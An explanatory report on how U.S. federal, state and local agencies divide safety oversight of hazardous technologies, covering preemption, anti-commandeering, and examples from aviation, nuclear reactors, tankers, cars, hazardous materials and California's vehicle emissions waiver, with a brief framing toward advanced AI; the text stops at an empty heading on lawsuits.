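# Dividing Safety Oversight of a New Technology Among Federal, State and Local Agencies

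## Levels of government, oversight functions and legal tools

In the United States, several public bodies usually share responsibility for the safety of a hazardous technology. A new car must meet federal safety standards, its driver holds a state license, and a city fire department responds if it catches fire. Drugs, aircraft, pipelines and nuclear plants each have a different arrangement, and lawmakers built most of these piecemeal, often after an accident. Advanced AI has no settled arrangement yet. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, point out that Congress has often had to decide how to divide authority with the states, on issues from nuclear power to genetically modified food. They find that it rarely took full control of a policy area. More often it gave the federal government and the states separate or overlapping roles, and adjusted the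 boundary later.

### Eight oversight functions

"Safety oversight" is shorthand for at least eight jobs.

- Setting standards means writing the rules that a product or its operator must meet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the federal Department of Transportation, does this for new cars.
- Approving products means deciding, before sale or operation, whether a particular product may go ahead. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for new drugs.
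- Inspecting means checking whether a product, site or operator meets the rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial nuclear facility.
- Enforcing means making violators comply, through fines, orders, recalls or prosecution. State police do this for traffic law.
- Receiving incident reports means collecting notices of accidents and near misses from the people who run the technology. The National Response Center, which the Coast Guard staffs, takes reports of oil and chemical spills.
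- Investigating accidents means finding out why something went wrong, in order to prevent the next one. In transport this falls to the National Transportation Safety Board.
- Responding to emergencies means rescuing people and containing the damage. The local fire department is usually first on the scene.
- Compensating victims means getting money to people whom the technology has injured. State courts do most of this through tort law, the body of civil law under which an injured person can sue.

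One agency need not do all of these jobs. No federal agency approves the crash safety of a new car model before it goes on sale. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and the agency then enforces those standards and manages recalls. Drug oversight relies much more on approval. The FDA also has a very wide reach. It estimates that the products it oversees account for about 21 cents of every dollar American consumers spend, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (2026). For food labels, Congress wrote national rules that it let states enforce but not change, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins.

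Drafters most easily overlook compensation. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), a nuclear laboratory whose employee had suffered plutonium contamination argued that only the federal government could punish conduct bearing on nuclear safety. The Supreme Court allowed punitive damages under state law. Congress had provided no federal remedy for such injuries, and the Court found it hard to believe that Congress would have taken away all recourse without saying so. Federal control of safety rules can therefore leave victims free to sue under state law, at least where Congress has not addressed such lawsuits.

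### Three levels of government

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. The most important for product safety is the power to regulate commerce among the states, which judges once read narrowly. The Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022), part of an official commentary on the Constitution, describes how the Supreme Court in 1918 struck down a federal ban on interstate trade in goods made with child labor, as an invasion of matters reserved to the states, and overruled that decision in 1941. Since the late 1930s the Court has generally upheld federal economic regulation. Regulating a technology that companies sell nationwide is well within the commerce power today, and the remaining limits mostly concern how Congress uses that power.

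Unlike the federal government, the states do not need a list of granted powers. They hold the police power, a general power of governing that includes regulation for public health, safety and welfare. It covers building codes, driver licensing and restaurant inspection, and has little to do with police officers. Rubenstein writes in *Federalism & Algorithms* that states may regulate AI unless and until Congress acts, because federal law can displace state law but the absence of federal law cannot.

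Under the federal Constitution, cities and counties have only the powers their state grants them, and the state can generally take those powers back. The Supreme Court has called them "convenient agencies" through which a state exercises its authority. As Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) explain in *Federal Preemption*, this view has affected how the Court reads federal statutes. The federal pesticide statute allows a "State" to regulate pesticides and does not mention towns, but in 1991 the Court upheld local pesticide ordinances, reasoning that a state may delegate its authority to local governments. In 2002 it read a trucking statute the same way for city rules on tow trucks. Congress must therefore be clear if it wants to keep cities from regulating a subject, and some statutes do this by naming "any political subdivision" of a state alongside the state itself.

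### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails when valid federal and state laws conflict. This displacement of state law is called preemption, and it takes three main forms.

Express preemption occurs when Congress or an agency states in the legal text that federal law displaces state law. The pesticide statute, for instance, bars states from adding to federal labeling requirements. *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (Hjelmaas, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court held that this clause blocks lawsuits over a missing cancer warning where the Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without one. In *Silkwood*, by contrast, the victims' lawsuits could proceed because federal law was silent on them.

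Field preemption does not require such a clause. Courts infer it when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate. Locomotive equipment and nuclear safety are two such fields. Because field preemption invalidates even state rules that agree with federal ones, courts have been wary of inferring it merely because federal rules are long and detailed, and they have defined some fields narrowly. California once made new nuclear plants conditional on a state finding that adequate means existed to store and dispose of spent fuel. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, finding that the state's motive was economic and unrelated to radiation safety.

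Conflict preemption applies when a state law is incompatible with a federal one. The Supreme Court has used avocados as a hypothetical example. If federal law forbade selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state forbade selling those with less than 8 percent, no one could sell avocados in that state without breaking one of the laws. A real example is the labeling of generic drugs. Federal law requires the label to match that of the brand-name drug, so a generic manufacturer cannot add the stronger warning that a plaintiff suing under state law says it should have given. Courts also find a conflict when it is possible to comply with both laws but the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. These rulings are harder to predict because they depend on how a judge describes the purpose of the federal law.

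Under the "presumption against preemption," courts are supposed to read a federal law as displacing the states' historic police powers only if that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose." Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and lower courts disagree about whether it still applies to express preemption clauses. It would be unwise to leave a gap in a statute and rely on the presumption to fill it.

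Three more terms describe what a federal law leaves to the states.

A floor is a federal minimum that states may exceed. Federal hazardous-waste law, for example, lets states and their localities impose stricter requirements than the federal ones, including on where a site may go.

A ceiling is a federal rule that states may not exceed. For medical devices, a state may not set any requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements for the device.

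A savings clause lists the state powers or lawsuits that a federal law leaves in place. Federal trucking law bars state laws related to the prices, routes and services of carriers and brokers, but a safety exception preserves "the safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles" (Public Citizen, *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*). In May 2026 the Supreme Court held that this exception allows a suit against a freight broker for negligently hiring a trucking company, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026).

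Savings clauses differ in strength. Some preserve whole categories of state law, while others provide only that existing legal remedies remain or that a company that complies with federal rules can still face liability in court. A clause that defeats express preemption does not automatically defeat implied preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied on the liability clause in the federal car-safety statute to hold that the statute's express preemption clause did not cover an injured driver's lawsuit. The Court still ruled against her because the suit conflicted with the federal regulatory scheme.

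### Why Congress cannot give the states orders

A federal agency rarely has enough inspectors to cover a whole country, and the states already employ many. However, under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress may not order the states to enforce federal rules. This limit shapes every arrangement in which states do federal safety work.

The rule took its modern form in the Supreme Court's *New York v. United States* (1992), a case about radioactive waste. Only three states had disposal sites for low-level waste from hospitals, laboratories and power plants, and they were tired of taking everyone else's. A 1985 statute, which grew out of a plan by the National Governors' Association, pressed the other states to provide for their own waste in three ways:

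- States with sites could put a surcharge on waste from outside, and part of that money went to states that met a series of deadlines.
- States that missed deadlines faced rising prices for their waste producers and then loss of access to the existing sites.
- A state that still had no solution by the final date had to take ownership of the waste at the producer's request, and became liable for damages if it failed to take possession promptly.

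The Court upheld the financial and access provisions, under which a state that refused to cooperate did not have to regulate or spend anything; the burden fell on the businesses that produced the waste. It struck down the ownership provision as "no choice at all" because states had to either take ownership of the waste or regulate, and Congress could not force them to do either.

Three justices dissented on that last point. Justice White stressed that the states had worked out the compromise themselves, that they had asked Congress to ratify it, and that New York had already benefited from it. Justice Stevens argued that the federal government had long required states to implement its laws, for example on railroads and the military draft. The majority answered White that state officials cannot waive the Constitution's division of power between the federal and state governments, because that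 division exists to protect individuals rather than state governments.

Five years later, in *Printz v. United States*, the Supreme Court (1997) extended the rule from legislatures to officers. A federal gun law had required state and local law enforcement officers to run background checks on buyers until a national system was ready. The Court held that Congress may not conscript state officers, whether or not the task involves policymaking, and that courts should not weigh burdens against benefits case by case. Congress therefore cannot simply assign safety oversight work to a county sheriff or a city fire marshal either.

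In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Court added that Congress cannot order a state legislature not to pass a law, just as it cannot order it to pass one. The Court gave three reasons for the whole doctrine: dividing power protects liberty, voters should be able to tell which government to blame, and Congress should not shift the cost of regulation onto the states. The third reason is probably the most tangible for safety programs, where the main expense is trained staff.

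The rule does not stop Congress from regulating states directly when the same law applies evenhandedly to private parties doing the same thing. In 2000 the Court upheld federal restrictions on the sale of drivers' personal data because they bound both state motor-vehicle departments and private resellers.

That leaves Congress with three lawful routes if it wants national rules that somebody actually enforces.

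Congress can offer states grants with conditions attached, and a state that dislikes the conditions can decline the money. In 2012 the Supreme Court found that threatening to end a state's existing Medicaid funding unless it expanded the program was coercive. The Constitution Annotated notes that this was the only time the Court had struck down a spending condition. The limit on coercive conditions should seldom affect a safety program, because a grant for pipeline or truck inspectors makes up a much smaller part of a state's budget than Medicaid does.

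Congress can offer the states a role. Under what the Supreme Court calls cooperative federalism, a state can choose either to regulate private activity according to federal standards or to have federal regulation displace its own law. Rubenstein describes this as a partnership within a nationally prescribed framework. In an early example from 1959, Congress allowed states to take over responsibility for certain nuclear materials if their rules were "coordinated and compatible" with the federal ones. States must be free to refuse such an offer, and some will, so a federal agency that relies on state partners needs a way to do the work itself in those states.

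Congress can also displace the states through preemption. Under *Murphy*, a valid preemption provision must act on private parties and cannot just instruct state governments. Fu and Phillips-Robins read this to mean that Congress may not bar state laws in a field without creating a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. That may be a little too strong, because the Constitution Annotated summarizes the decision as also allowing Congress to give private parties a federal right to be free from state regulation. Congress did something close to that with airlines in 1978, when it cut back its own economic regulation and barred the states from setting rates, routes or services. Still, Fu and Phillips-Robins are right that when Congress has preempted state law on a new technology, it has typically put a federal rule in its place.

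### Two kinds of division, and an order for the decisions

These doctrines concern the division between levels of government, but responsibility is also divided among agencies at the same level. Within the federal Department of Transportation, NHTSA regulates vehicles, the Federal Highway Administration deals with roads, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration oversees interstate trucking companies and their drivers. Neither preemption nor the anti-commandeering rule governs that split. Congress can give its own agencies orders, merge them or break them up, as it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The typical problems are duplicated work and hazards that no agency considers its responsibility. These problems can be deadly. Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958 after collisions between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate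 sets of rules.

It is best to decide first which level of government should handle each oversight function, because the other decisions depend on it. The next step is to decide how national and state rules relate, including any floors, ceilings and savings clauses. The third is to decide whether states should inspect and enforce on the federal government's behalf, who audits them, and what happens when a state program fails. The fourth is to divide work among agencies at the same level, which includes deciding whether one agency may both promote and regulate a technology, who investigates accidents, and how to handle overlaps and gaps. Local agencies come last, even though they often reach an accident first, because the information, equipment and money they need depend on what the other agencies have agreed to supply. Automated vehicles, in which software takes over the driver's job, show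 how well such a division works when the technology changes. Most of these decisions are still open for the most capable general-purpose AI models.

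## Deciding which level of government does what

Lawmakers assign an oversight function to the federal, state or local level based mainly on five considerations: whether the harm crosses borders, how much the product benefits from economies of scale, where the expertise is, how much local conditions differ, and how fast someone has to act. For most technologies, these considerations point to different levels for different functions.

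### The lowest level that bears the full effects

According to a prominent strain of economic theory, as Fu and Phillips-Robins summarize it, the most local government that can manage an issue should handle it, provided that government also bears the full effects of its policy. Local officials know their area and can fit rules to what residents want, and different places can try different rules. The second condition limits how local authority should be, because a government that bears only part of the costs and benefits of its policy will tend to regulate too strictly or too loosely.

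Suppose a factory's emissions do $10 million of damage a year, $2 million of it inside the state and $8 million downwind in other states, and controls would cost $5 million. A state that considers only its own residents will not require the controls, although they are worth twice their cost. Now suppose a labeling rule would save the state's residents $2 million and cost $5 million, of which only $1 million falls within the state. The state would gain $1 million by adopting the rule, while the country as a whole would lose $3 million.

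*Functional Government in 3-D* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2014), a study by two law professors of how legislatures divide authority, describes two cases where leaving standards to states or towns could cause problems. When the federal government began to set pollution standards in the 1960s, it started with pollution that crossed state lines. The state where the pollution originated had little incentive to control it, and the states it harmed had no authority to do so. Congress also kept standard setting for nuclear waste sites federal, out of concern that states and towns would obstruct facilities whose benefits went mostly to people elsewhere.

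A state might also regulate too little even when the harm stays within its borders, because it is competing for employers. A 1977 House report on air pollution warned that, without federal policy, states could be forced into a "bidding war" for industry. The legal scholar Richard Revesz challenged this "race to the bottom" argument in 1992, and that argument is probably a weaker reason for federal control than harm that visibly crosses a state border.

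### Scale, expertise, local conditions and speed

Economies of scale favor national rules because a company that sells one design everywhere loses money on every local variation. Fu and Phillips-Robins give commercial aviation and drug development as examples. Policymakers should weigh what consumers gain from rules that fit their area against what firms lose by following several sets. The loss depends on how many sets there are. By the late 1960s carmakers had learned that they could manage two emissions standards, one for California and one for the rest of the country, but not more.

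Expertise also tends to favor the federal government, at least in technical fields. The FDA employs thousands of scientists, and few states could assemble a similar staff. But expertise is the easiest of the five considerations to change, since a government can hire or borrow experts. In the 1960s Congress paid for research into the causes and effects of pollution because the states could not afford it, and expected states and cities to use the results in their own rules. A shortage of experts in the states may therefore justify federal research without justifying federal control of everything else.

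Differences in local conditions favor state or local oversight. In 1852, in *Cooley v. Board of Wardens*, the Supreme Court upheld state rules on harbor pilots. The Court said that some subjects of commerce demand "a single uniform rule," while others demand diversity because only varied rules can meet "the local necessities of navigation." Pilots are useful because they know a particular harbor, and a national rule cannot provide that knowledge.

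An urgent function should go to the body that can both see the problem and act on it in time. That is usually a local body, because a fire crew ten minutes away is more useful than a better-equipped one in Washington. The exception is an urgent decision that depends on information from many places. Until April 1970, 21 regional centers each controlled the flow of air traffic in their own areas. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a central facility, because no regional center had enough information to judge the state of the whole system.

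### Three questions for each function

Camacho and Glicksman argue that lawmakers should decide, separately for each function, how centralized authority should be, how far agencies' authority should overlap and how closely the agencies should coordinate. Lawmakers usually consider only centralization. Camacho and Glicksman judge the answers by their effectiveness, efficiency, equity and legitimacy. Legitimacy includes resistance to "capture," in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

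By their definition, two agencies overlap only if they perform the same function on the same subject. If one agency writes the standards for a factory and another inspects it, they share a subject but do not overlap.

Mixing up the three questions leads to reorganizations that don't solve the problems they were meant to solve. In 2012 President Obama proposed merging six business and trade agencies into one department. The stated problems were duplicated work and poor coordination, but his remedy was to centralize the agencies. The new department would have had four divisions whose responsibilities still seemed to overlap. Congress could have given each existing agency a distinct job, or required the agencies to coordinate, without merging them.

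Overlap costs money and can produce conflicting rules, but it also lets a second regulator act when the first does not, and an industry has to capture two agencies instead of one. Scholars disagree about how well this safeguard works, because each agency may assume the other is dealing with the problem. Camacho and Glicksman think this depends on a program's history and on what its designers fear most. Overlap is most valuable where too little regulation would cause severe or irreversible harm.

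Coordination helps agencies share knowledge and avoid working against each other, but it takes staff time and can encourage groupthink. Agencies can coordinate closely even when their jobs are entirely different, or do the same job independently.

The authors then offer some general answers:

- Research, the distribution of information and funding are the best candidates for central control or close coordination, because the scientific questions are mostly the same everywhere and duplicate studies waste money.
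- Monitoring of local conditions should be decentralized, with a common system for sharing the results.
- Planning should also be decentralized, but each planner needs a distinct area of responsibility and must coordinate with the others. A federal agency that brings food and water to a disaster has to know where local officials are sending people.
- Implementation and enforcement have the strongest case for decentralized and fairly independent authority. A central agency should be able to step in if local enforcement drifts from the national standard.

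The Clean Air Act contains such a mixture. Camacho and Glicksman, in *A Better Approach to Factoring Federalism Considerations into Regulatory Strategies*, describe how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alone sets the national limits on pollution in the air. States write the plans for meeting those limits, subject to EPA approval, and both levels can enforce the plans.

It is harder to decide which level of government should set standards. *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), by the same two professors, discusses a federal decision to revoke California's permission to set its own greenhouse gas standards for new cars. The agencies defended the decision by citing the savings from a uniform rule. Camacho and Glicksman reply that this ignored the benefits of a second standard setter, which can try new approaches and provide a safeguard if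 federal rules are weak. They concede that people with different priorities could reach a different conclusion. Policymakers can use their method to identify the tradeoffs of each choice, but must still decide which tradeoffs to accept.

The paper is also biased toward the field that supplied most of its examples. If Ohio imposes a stricter limit on a factory in Ohio, a factory in Texas can carry on as before, so letting states add their own standards causes fairly few problems. It causes many more for aircraft and ships, which move between jurisdictions. The paper calls its general answers preliminary, and its list of functions leaves out accident investigation and compensation.

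### Aircraft, reactors and ships

Aviation regulation is almost exclusively federal. The FAA writes the safety rules, certifies aircraft and pilots, and manages the airspace, although it delegates some certification work to manufacturers. In *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California city's ban on jet takeoffs between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The ban affected only one regularly scheduled flight a week. But the majority was concerned that if many cities did the same, airlines would bunch their flights into the hours before each curfew, which would worsen congestion and could increase noise when it annoyed people most. The FAA would also lose much of its flexibility in managing traffic.

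The vote was five to four. The dissent seems stronger on the wording of the statutes. The 1972 noise law had no preemption clause, and committees in both houses wrote that it would not change the existing balance between federal and local authority. The majority is more convincing on how the airspace works. Noise is a local harm, but a curfew at one airport changes traffic at others, so the city that imposes it does not bear all the effects.

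Even in aviation, local governments still make some decisions on the ground. The Court did not decide what a city may do as the owner of an airport, and many cities had long restricted the use of airports they owned. Local governments also kept the power to decide what people may build near airports.

Responsibility for nuclear reactors is divided differently. As Camacho and Glicksman read *Pacific Gas and Electric*, the 1983 case about California's spent-fuel law, the federal government controls how a plant operates, but a state may still refuse to allow one for economic reasons, such as the price of its electricity. Federal control of safety makes sense because a severe accident could spread contamination across state lines, the necessary expertise is rare, and few states would have enough reactors to keep a full staff of specialists busy. The cost of the electricity, by contrast, falls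 largely on customers whose utilities the state already regulates. For smaller uses of radioactive material, such as those in hospitals, most states do the licensing.

The reactor division is weak because it depends on a state's reasons. A state may refuse a reactor over cost but not over radiation, so a legislature worried about radiation can write a law about cost. Exclusive federal control of safety also has a drawback, since a company that disagrees with the sole regulator cannot turn to another. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of imposing burdens well beyond what safety justifies.

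For ships, the line depends on whether a rule concerns the vessel in general or a particular stretch of water. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, Washington State adopted its own rules for tankers. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Locke* (2000), a unanimous Court struck down four of them:

- training requirements for crews
- a requirement that crews be proficient in English
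- a general rule on how many people must keep watch
- a duty to report accidents and near misses, wherever in the world they had happened

Federal law reserves the design, equipment, operation and crewing of tankers to the national government. A state may still regulate on the basis of "the peculiarities of local waters," such as a narrow or shallow channel, unless the Coast Guard has adopted a rule on the subject or decided that none is needed. The Court listed some signs of a valid local rule: it does not affect how the ship operates elsewhere, require changes to the ship's basic systems, or substantially burden the ship in local waters, and a captain is unlikely to break it by accident. A state can therefore require a tug escort, which is needed only in that waterway, but it cannot impose a language requirement on the crew, because the operator must choose the crew before the voyage begins,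 perhaps thousands of miles away. California had a permissible rule setting a minimum clearance for ships near an offshore mooring at Huntington Beach, and shippers had not challenged it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Curbs State Rules on Tankers*.

Even the national level can be too low for setting tanker safety rules. Thirteen governments complained to the United States about Washington State's rules, because shipping relies on each country accepting the safety certificates that others issue. But Washington had a stronger reason than anyone else to insist on careful crews, because an oil spill in Puget Sound would mostly harm the state. The Court's ruling left the state with part of what it wanted, since states can still make polluters pay for spills. The reporting rule may have been the easiest of the four to replace. The Coast Guard could give the state much of the information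 by passing on reports it already received, without requiring a second filing.

### The ordinary car

Oversight of cars is the most divided of the four. The federal government handles vehicle standards and recalls. NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2016) lists the states' responsibilities as licensing drivers, registering vehicles, writing and enforcing traffic laws, and regulating insurance and liability. States can also choose to inspect vehicles. The grid below adds local bodies and the remaining oversight functions.

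| Function | Federal | State | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Safety standards for new vehicles and equipment | Traffic law, driver qualifications, insurance rules | Parking rules and some speed limits |
| Approving products | No approval before sale; manufacturers certify their own vehicles | Vehicle registration and driver licenses | Little or no role |
| Inspecting | Compliance tests on new vehicles | Periodic inspections in some states | Roadside checks by police |
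| Enforcing | Recalls and penalties against manufacturers | State police; license suspensions | City police and county sheriffs |
| Receiving incident reports | Defect reports from manufacturers, complaints from owners | Statewide crash records | Police crash reports |
| Investigating accidents | Defect investigations; studies of selected crashes | Serious crashes, especially on highways | Most other crashes |
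| Responding to emergencies | No routine role | State police on highways | Fire, ambulance and police services |
| Compensating victims | No general fund for crash victims | Courts, liability law and insurance | Little or no role |

Most of the tasks in the federal column are there because of economies of scale. A manufacturer sells the same model in every state, and redesigning its brakes for each one would be very expensive. National defect reports also help, because a fault that causes three crashes in each of 20 states may look like bad luck to each state, while an agency that sees all 60 has a chance of noticing the pattern. A nationwide recall then reaches affected cars wherever they are.

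Rules for using cars depend much more on local conditions. Snow, mountain roads and crowded streets require different rules, and a speed limit mostly affects people who live or drive where it applies. Licensing and traffic enforcement also require offices and officers throughout the country. Local services handle emergency response because injured people need help quickly.

The considerations conflict in several places. Drivers cross state lines, so a state that licenses dangerous ones also puts people in other states at risk. That is a reason to make licensing federal, but the country accepts the risk for ordinary drivers, and each state generally honors the others' licenses. Commercial drivers may cross borders every day, so federal rules cover matters such as their working hours and drug testing, while the states still issue the licenses. Splitting a function this way is often better than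 arguing over which level should have all of it.

Vehicle inspection has a similar problem. Worn brakes are dangerous in any state, but each state decides whether to require inspections. The case for the current division of responsibility is weaker here, and it rests mainly on the cost of a national inspection service and the states' existing role in registration.

Leaving compensation to the states conflicts with economies of scale. A state court hears an injured person's claim close to home, under that state's law, but a verdict that a design was unsafe can put pressure on a manufacturer to change a car it sells everywhere. If liability were assigned by the same reasoning as design standards, it would be federal. States handle it more because of their long responsibility for injury law than because of any of the five considerations.

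The division also depends on officials being able to distinguish the vehicle from its driver. NHTSA regulates the safety of the vehicle's design and performance, while the states regulate the human driver and the vehicle's operation. This distinction is much harder to make when the manufacturer's software does the driving.

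## Setting how national and state rules relate

Federal and state rules often cover the same product, even after lawmakers have assigned each function to a level of government. Congress has to decide what happens when the rules differ. It has used at least six kinds of clause to do this, and its choice can determine whether a state rule remains in force.

Suppose a federal agency requires large home batteries to shut off before 80°C. After several garage fires, one state requires every such battery sold there to shut off before 70°C. A battery that meets the state's limit also meets the federal one, but it costs more and shuts off more often in hot weather.

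### Floors and ceilings

A floor, such as the one in federal hazardous-waste law, bars only state requirements "less stringent" than the federal ones. It would allow the 70°C battery rule but not a state rule of 90°C. Floors work best when it is obvious which of two rules is stricter. If the state had instead required a different kind of shut-off switch that prevented more fires but failed more often, a court would have trouble deciding whether the state's rule was more or less stringent than the federal one.

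A ceiling such as the medical-device clause would preempt the 70°C rule, no matter how many fires it prevented. The device statute does, however, let the FDA exempt a state requirement that is stricter than the federal one or that "compelling local conditions" call for.

Some ceilings apply only where the federal agency has already acted. Under the car-safety statute, once a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may keep only an identical standard on that aspect. If the battery law worked this way and the agency had regulated only the strength of the casing, the state could keep its shut-off rule. The car statute also lets a state set stricter requirements for vehicles it buys for its own use. With a similar exception in the battery law, a state that lost its 70°C rule could still require the batteries it buys for its own buildings to meet it.

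### States first, then the federal regulator

The 1970 railroad clause in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires safety rules to be "nationally uniform to the extent practicable." A state may still regulate until the Secretary of Transportation issues a rule "covering the subject matter." After that, a stricter state rule is allowed only if it is necessary to deal with an "essentially local" hazard, is compatible with federal law, and does not unreasonably burden interstate commerce.

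The 70°C rule would therefore remain in force until the federal agency adopted its 80°C rule. The federal rule would then probably override it, because people keep batteries in garages all over the country and courts have read "essentially local" narrowly. The state might have a better chance of keeping a rule for one desert town where garages get unusually hot, but it would still have to explain why a national standard could not deal with the problem.

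An advantage of this clause is that a federal agency must actually use its power to regulate before it can keep the states out. The drawback is that a weak federal rule displaces a strong state rule as thoroughly as a good federal rule would.

How much state law survives also depends on what "covering" means. In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), the widow of a truck driver killed at a Georgia crossing argued that the train had been going too fast and that the crossing needed better warning devices. The Supreme Court held that federal speed limits covered train speed, so she could not sue over the speed of a train that had obeyed them, but it let her claim about the warning devices proceed. A legal digest from the National Academies Press therefore overstates the ruling when it describes the case as preempting virtually all state-law suits over railroad safety.

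In 2007, Congress added a subsection that lets an injured person sue a railroad for violating a federal standard, a plan that federal rules required it to draw up, or a state rule that the clause leaves in force. Congress applied the subsection to events going back to January 18, 2002, when a derailment near Minot, North Dakota, released a cloud of ammonia. A federal court had dismissed residents' lawsuits under the older wording.

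### Letting the agency rule on disputes

The hazardous-materials clause, also in the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, covers the transport of dangerous goods. A state, local or tribal requirement falls if nobody can comply with both it and federal law, or if it is an obstacle to carrying out federal law. According to PHMSA's *Preemption Index*, a guide from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, regulators and courts already used these two tests before 1990. In that year Congress wrote them into the statute and added a stricter test for certain subjects, on which a state rule must be "substantively the same" as the federal one:

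- how to classify and describe a material
- packing, handling, labeling and warning placards
- shipping documents
- written reports of accidental releases
- the design, manufacture and testing of containers

All of these travel with the shipment. A trucker carrying acid through four states cannot repack and relabel it at each border. However, states may choose their own penalties and enforcement procedures. They may also charge fair fees if the money goes to purposes such as enforcement and emergency response.

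If battery design were on the list, the 70°C rule would immediately be invalid. If it were not, the rule would pass the dual-compliance test, because one battery can meet both limits, and the dispute would be over whether the state was obstructing federal policy.

Unusually, the clause lets a company, state, city or tribe that a requirement directly affects ask the Department of Transportation to settle that argument. The department must decide within 180 days of publishing notice of the request, or explain the delay and estimate how much longer it needs. The applicant can go to court instead, but once the notice is published, it generally has to wait until the department decides or 180 days have passed since it filed the request. The department's list of *Preemption Determinations* includes cases about bonds that Massachusetts, Maryland and Pennsylvania required for vehicles carrying hazardous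 waste, and about the form that Illinois required for waste shipments.

A state can also concede that federal law displaces its rule and ask for a waiver. The department may grant one if the state rule protects the public at least as well as federal law and does not unreasonably burden commerce. The 70°C rule would easily meet the first condition. Whether it met the second would depend on whether manufacturers had to run a separate production line for one state.

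An agency that works with shippers every day should be able to resolve these disputes more cheaply than a court unfamiliar with the subject. But the agency is judging the reach of its own rules, which is a good reason to keep the courts available as an alternative.

### California's waiver and its cancellation

Congress preempted state emission standards for new vehicles in 1967 but made an exception for California. Under the U.S. Code's *State standards* section, the EPA must waive preemption for any state that had adopted such standards before March 30, 1966, and only California had. California must determine that its standards are, "in the aggregate," at least as protective as the federal ones. The EPA can refuse a waiver only if that determination is arbitrary, if California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions," or if the standards are inconsistent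 with a federal provision on vehicle standards. Since 1977, other states have been allowed to adopt standards identical to California's if manufacturers get two years' notice.

If the battery law had this clause, whether the 70°C rule could stand would depend on which state wrote it. The favored state could probably get a waiver. Any other state could copy that state's limit but could not choose 65°C, so manufacturers would never face more than two standards.

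The federal government has learned a good deal from this arrangement. In 1988, California required onboard devices that diagnose emission faults, two years before Congress did, according to Judge Beryl Howell's opinion in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and fully denied only one. By 2025, 17 other states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards. California's air regulator estimated that the states following them accounted for about 40 percent of new light-vehicle registrations.

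In February 2025 the EPA reclassified three waivers, all already in effect, as "rules" and sent them to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets the Senate cancel an agency rule by simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. After a cancellation, the agency cannot issue substantially the same rule again without new legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists the regulations that depended on the three waivers: one phasing out sales of new gas-powered cars by 2035, one requiring a growing share of zero-emission trucks, and one tightening limits on nitrogen oxides. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* that Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief. The president signed the cancellations in June 2025.

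California and ten other states sued the same day. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, they argued that a waiver is an order about one state, and that the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had found that the 1996 law did not apply. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied that no court can hear a claim that Congress broke the 1996 law by passing legislation, which is a serious obstacle for the states. At a February 2026 hearing, the judge said certain claims faced "a significant challenge" because of an earlier appeals court decision, Law360 reported. In July 2026 the appeals court ruled on which trade groups could join the case, but the docket shows no decision yet on whether the cancellations were lawful.

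The EPA reclassified four more waivers in June 2026, one of them from 2009, and another two in July. California has had more success against these reclassifications because it sued over the agency's conduct before Congress had voted. On September 2 Judge Howell blocked the reclassification of the first four, noting that the waivers stated they were not rules. Ten days later she did the same for the other two. Her orders bind the EPA, but the court had no power to stop Congress from voting. The EPA appealed, and on October 20 the judge paused the case until the appeals court rules, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. EPA* (2026).

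The waiver lasted for more than half a century because successive administrations chose to accept it. Then, within a few months, manufacturers and the states that had copied California lost rules they had based their plans on. A new statute could reduce this risk by specifying that a waiver is not a rule under the 1996 law, and perhaps by guaranteeing each waiver a minimum term. Congress could still repeal the statute by ordinary legislation, but opponents would generally need 60 votes in the Senate.

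### One national rule that states enforce

Food manufacturers began lobbying for national nutrition labels in the late 1980s, when many states were considering their own labeling bills. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that state leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement, and that the first Bush administration was also skeptical. The administration came to support national labels after legislators wrote strict rules and let states enforce them.

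Under the 1990 law, a state may not require nutrition labeling that is "not identical" to the federal requirement, but it may sue in its own name over food located in the state. It must give the FDA 30 days' notice, and it cannot proceed while the FDA is diligently prosecuting a case about the same food.

Under such a clause, the state in the battery example would lose its 70°C rule, but it could sue a manufacturer for selling batteries that kept running past 80°C. A state that mainly worries that the federal government won't enforce the rules may value the power to sue more than the power to write a stricter rule, but that power wouldn't help a state that thinks 80°C is too hot.

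### What happens to lawsuits

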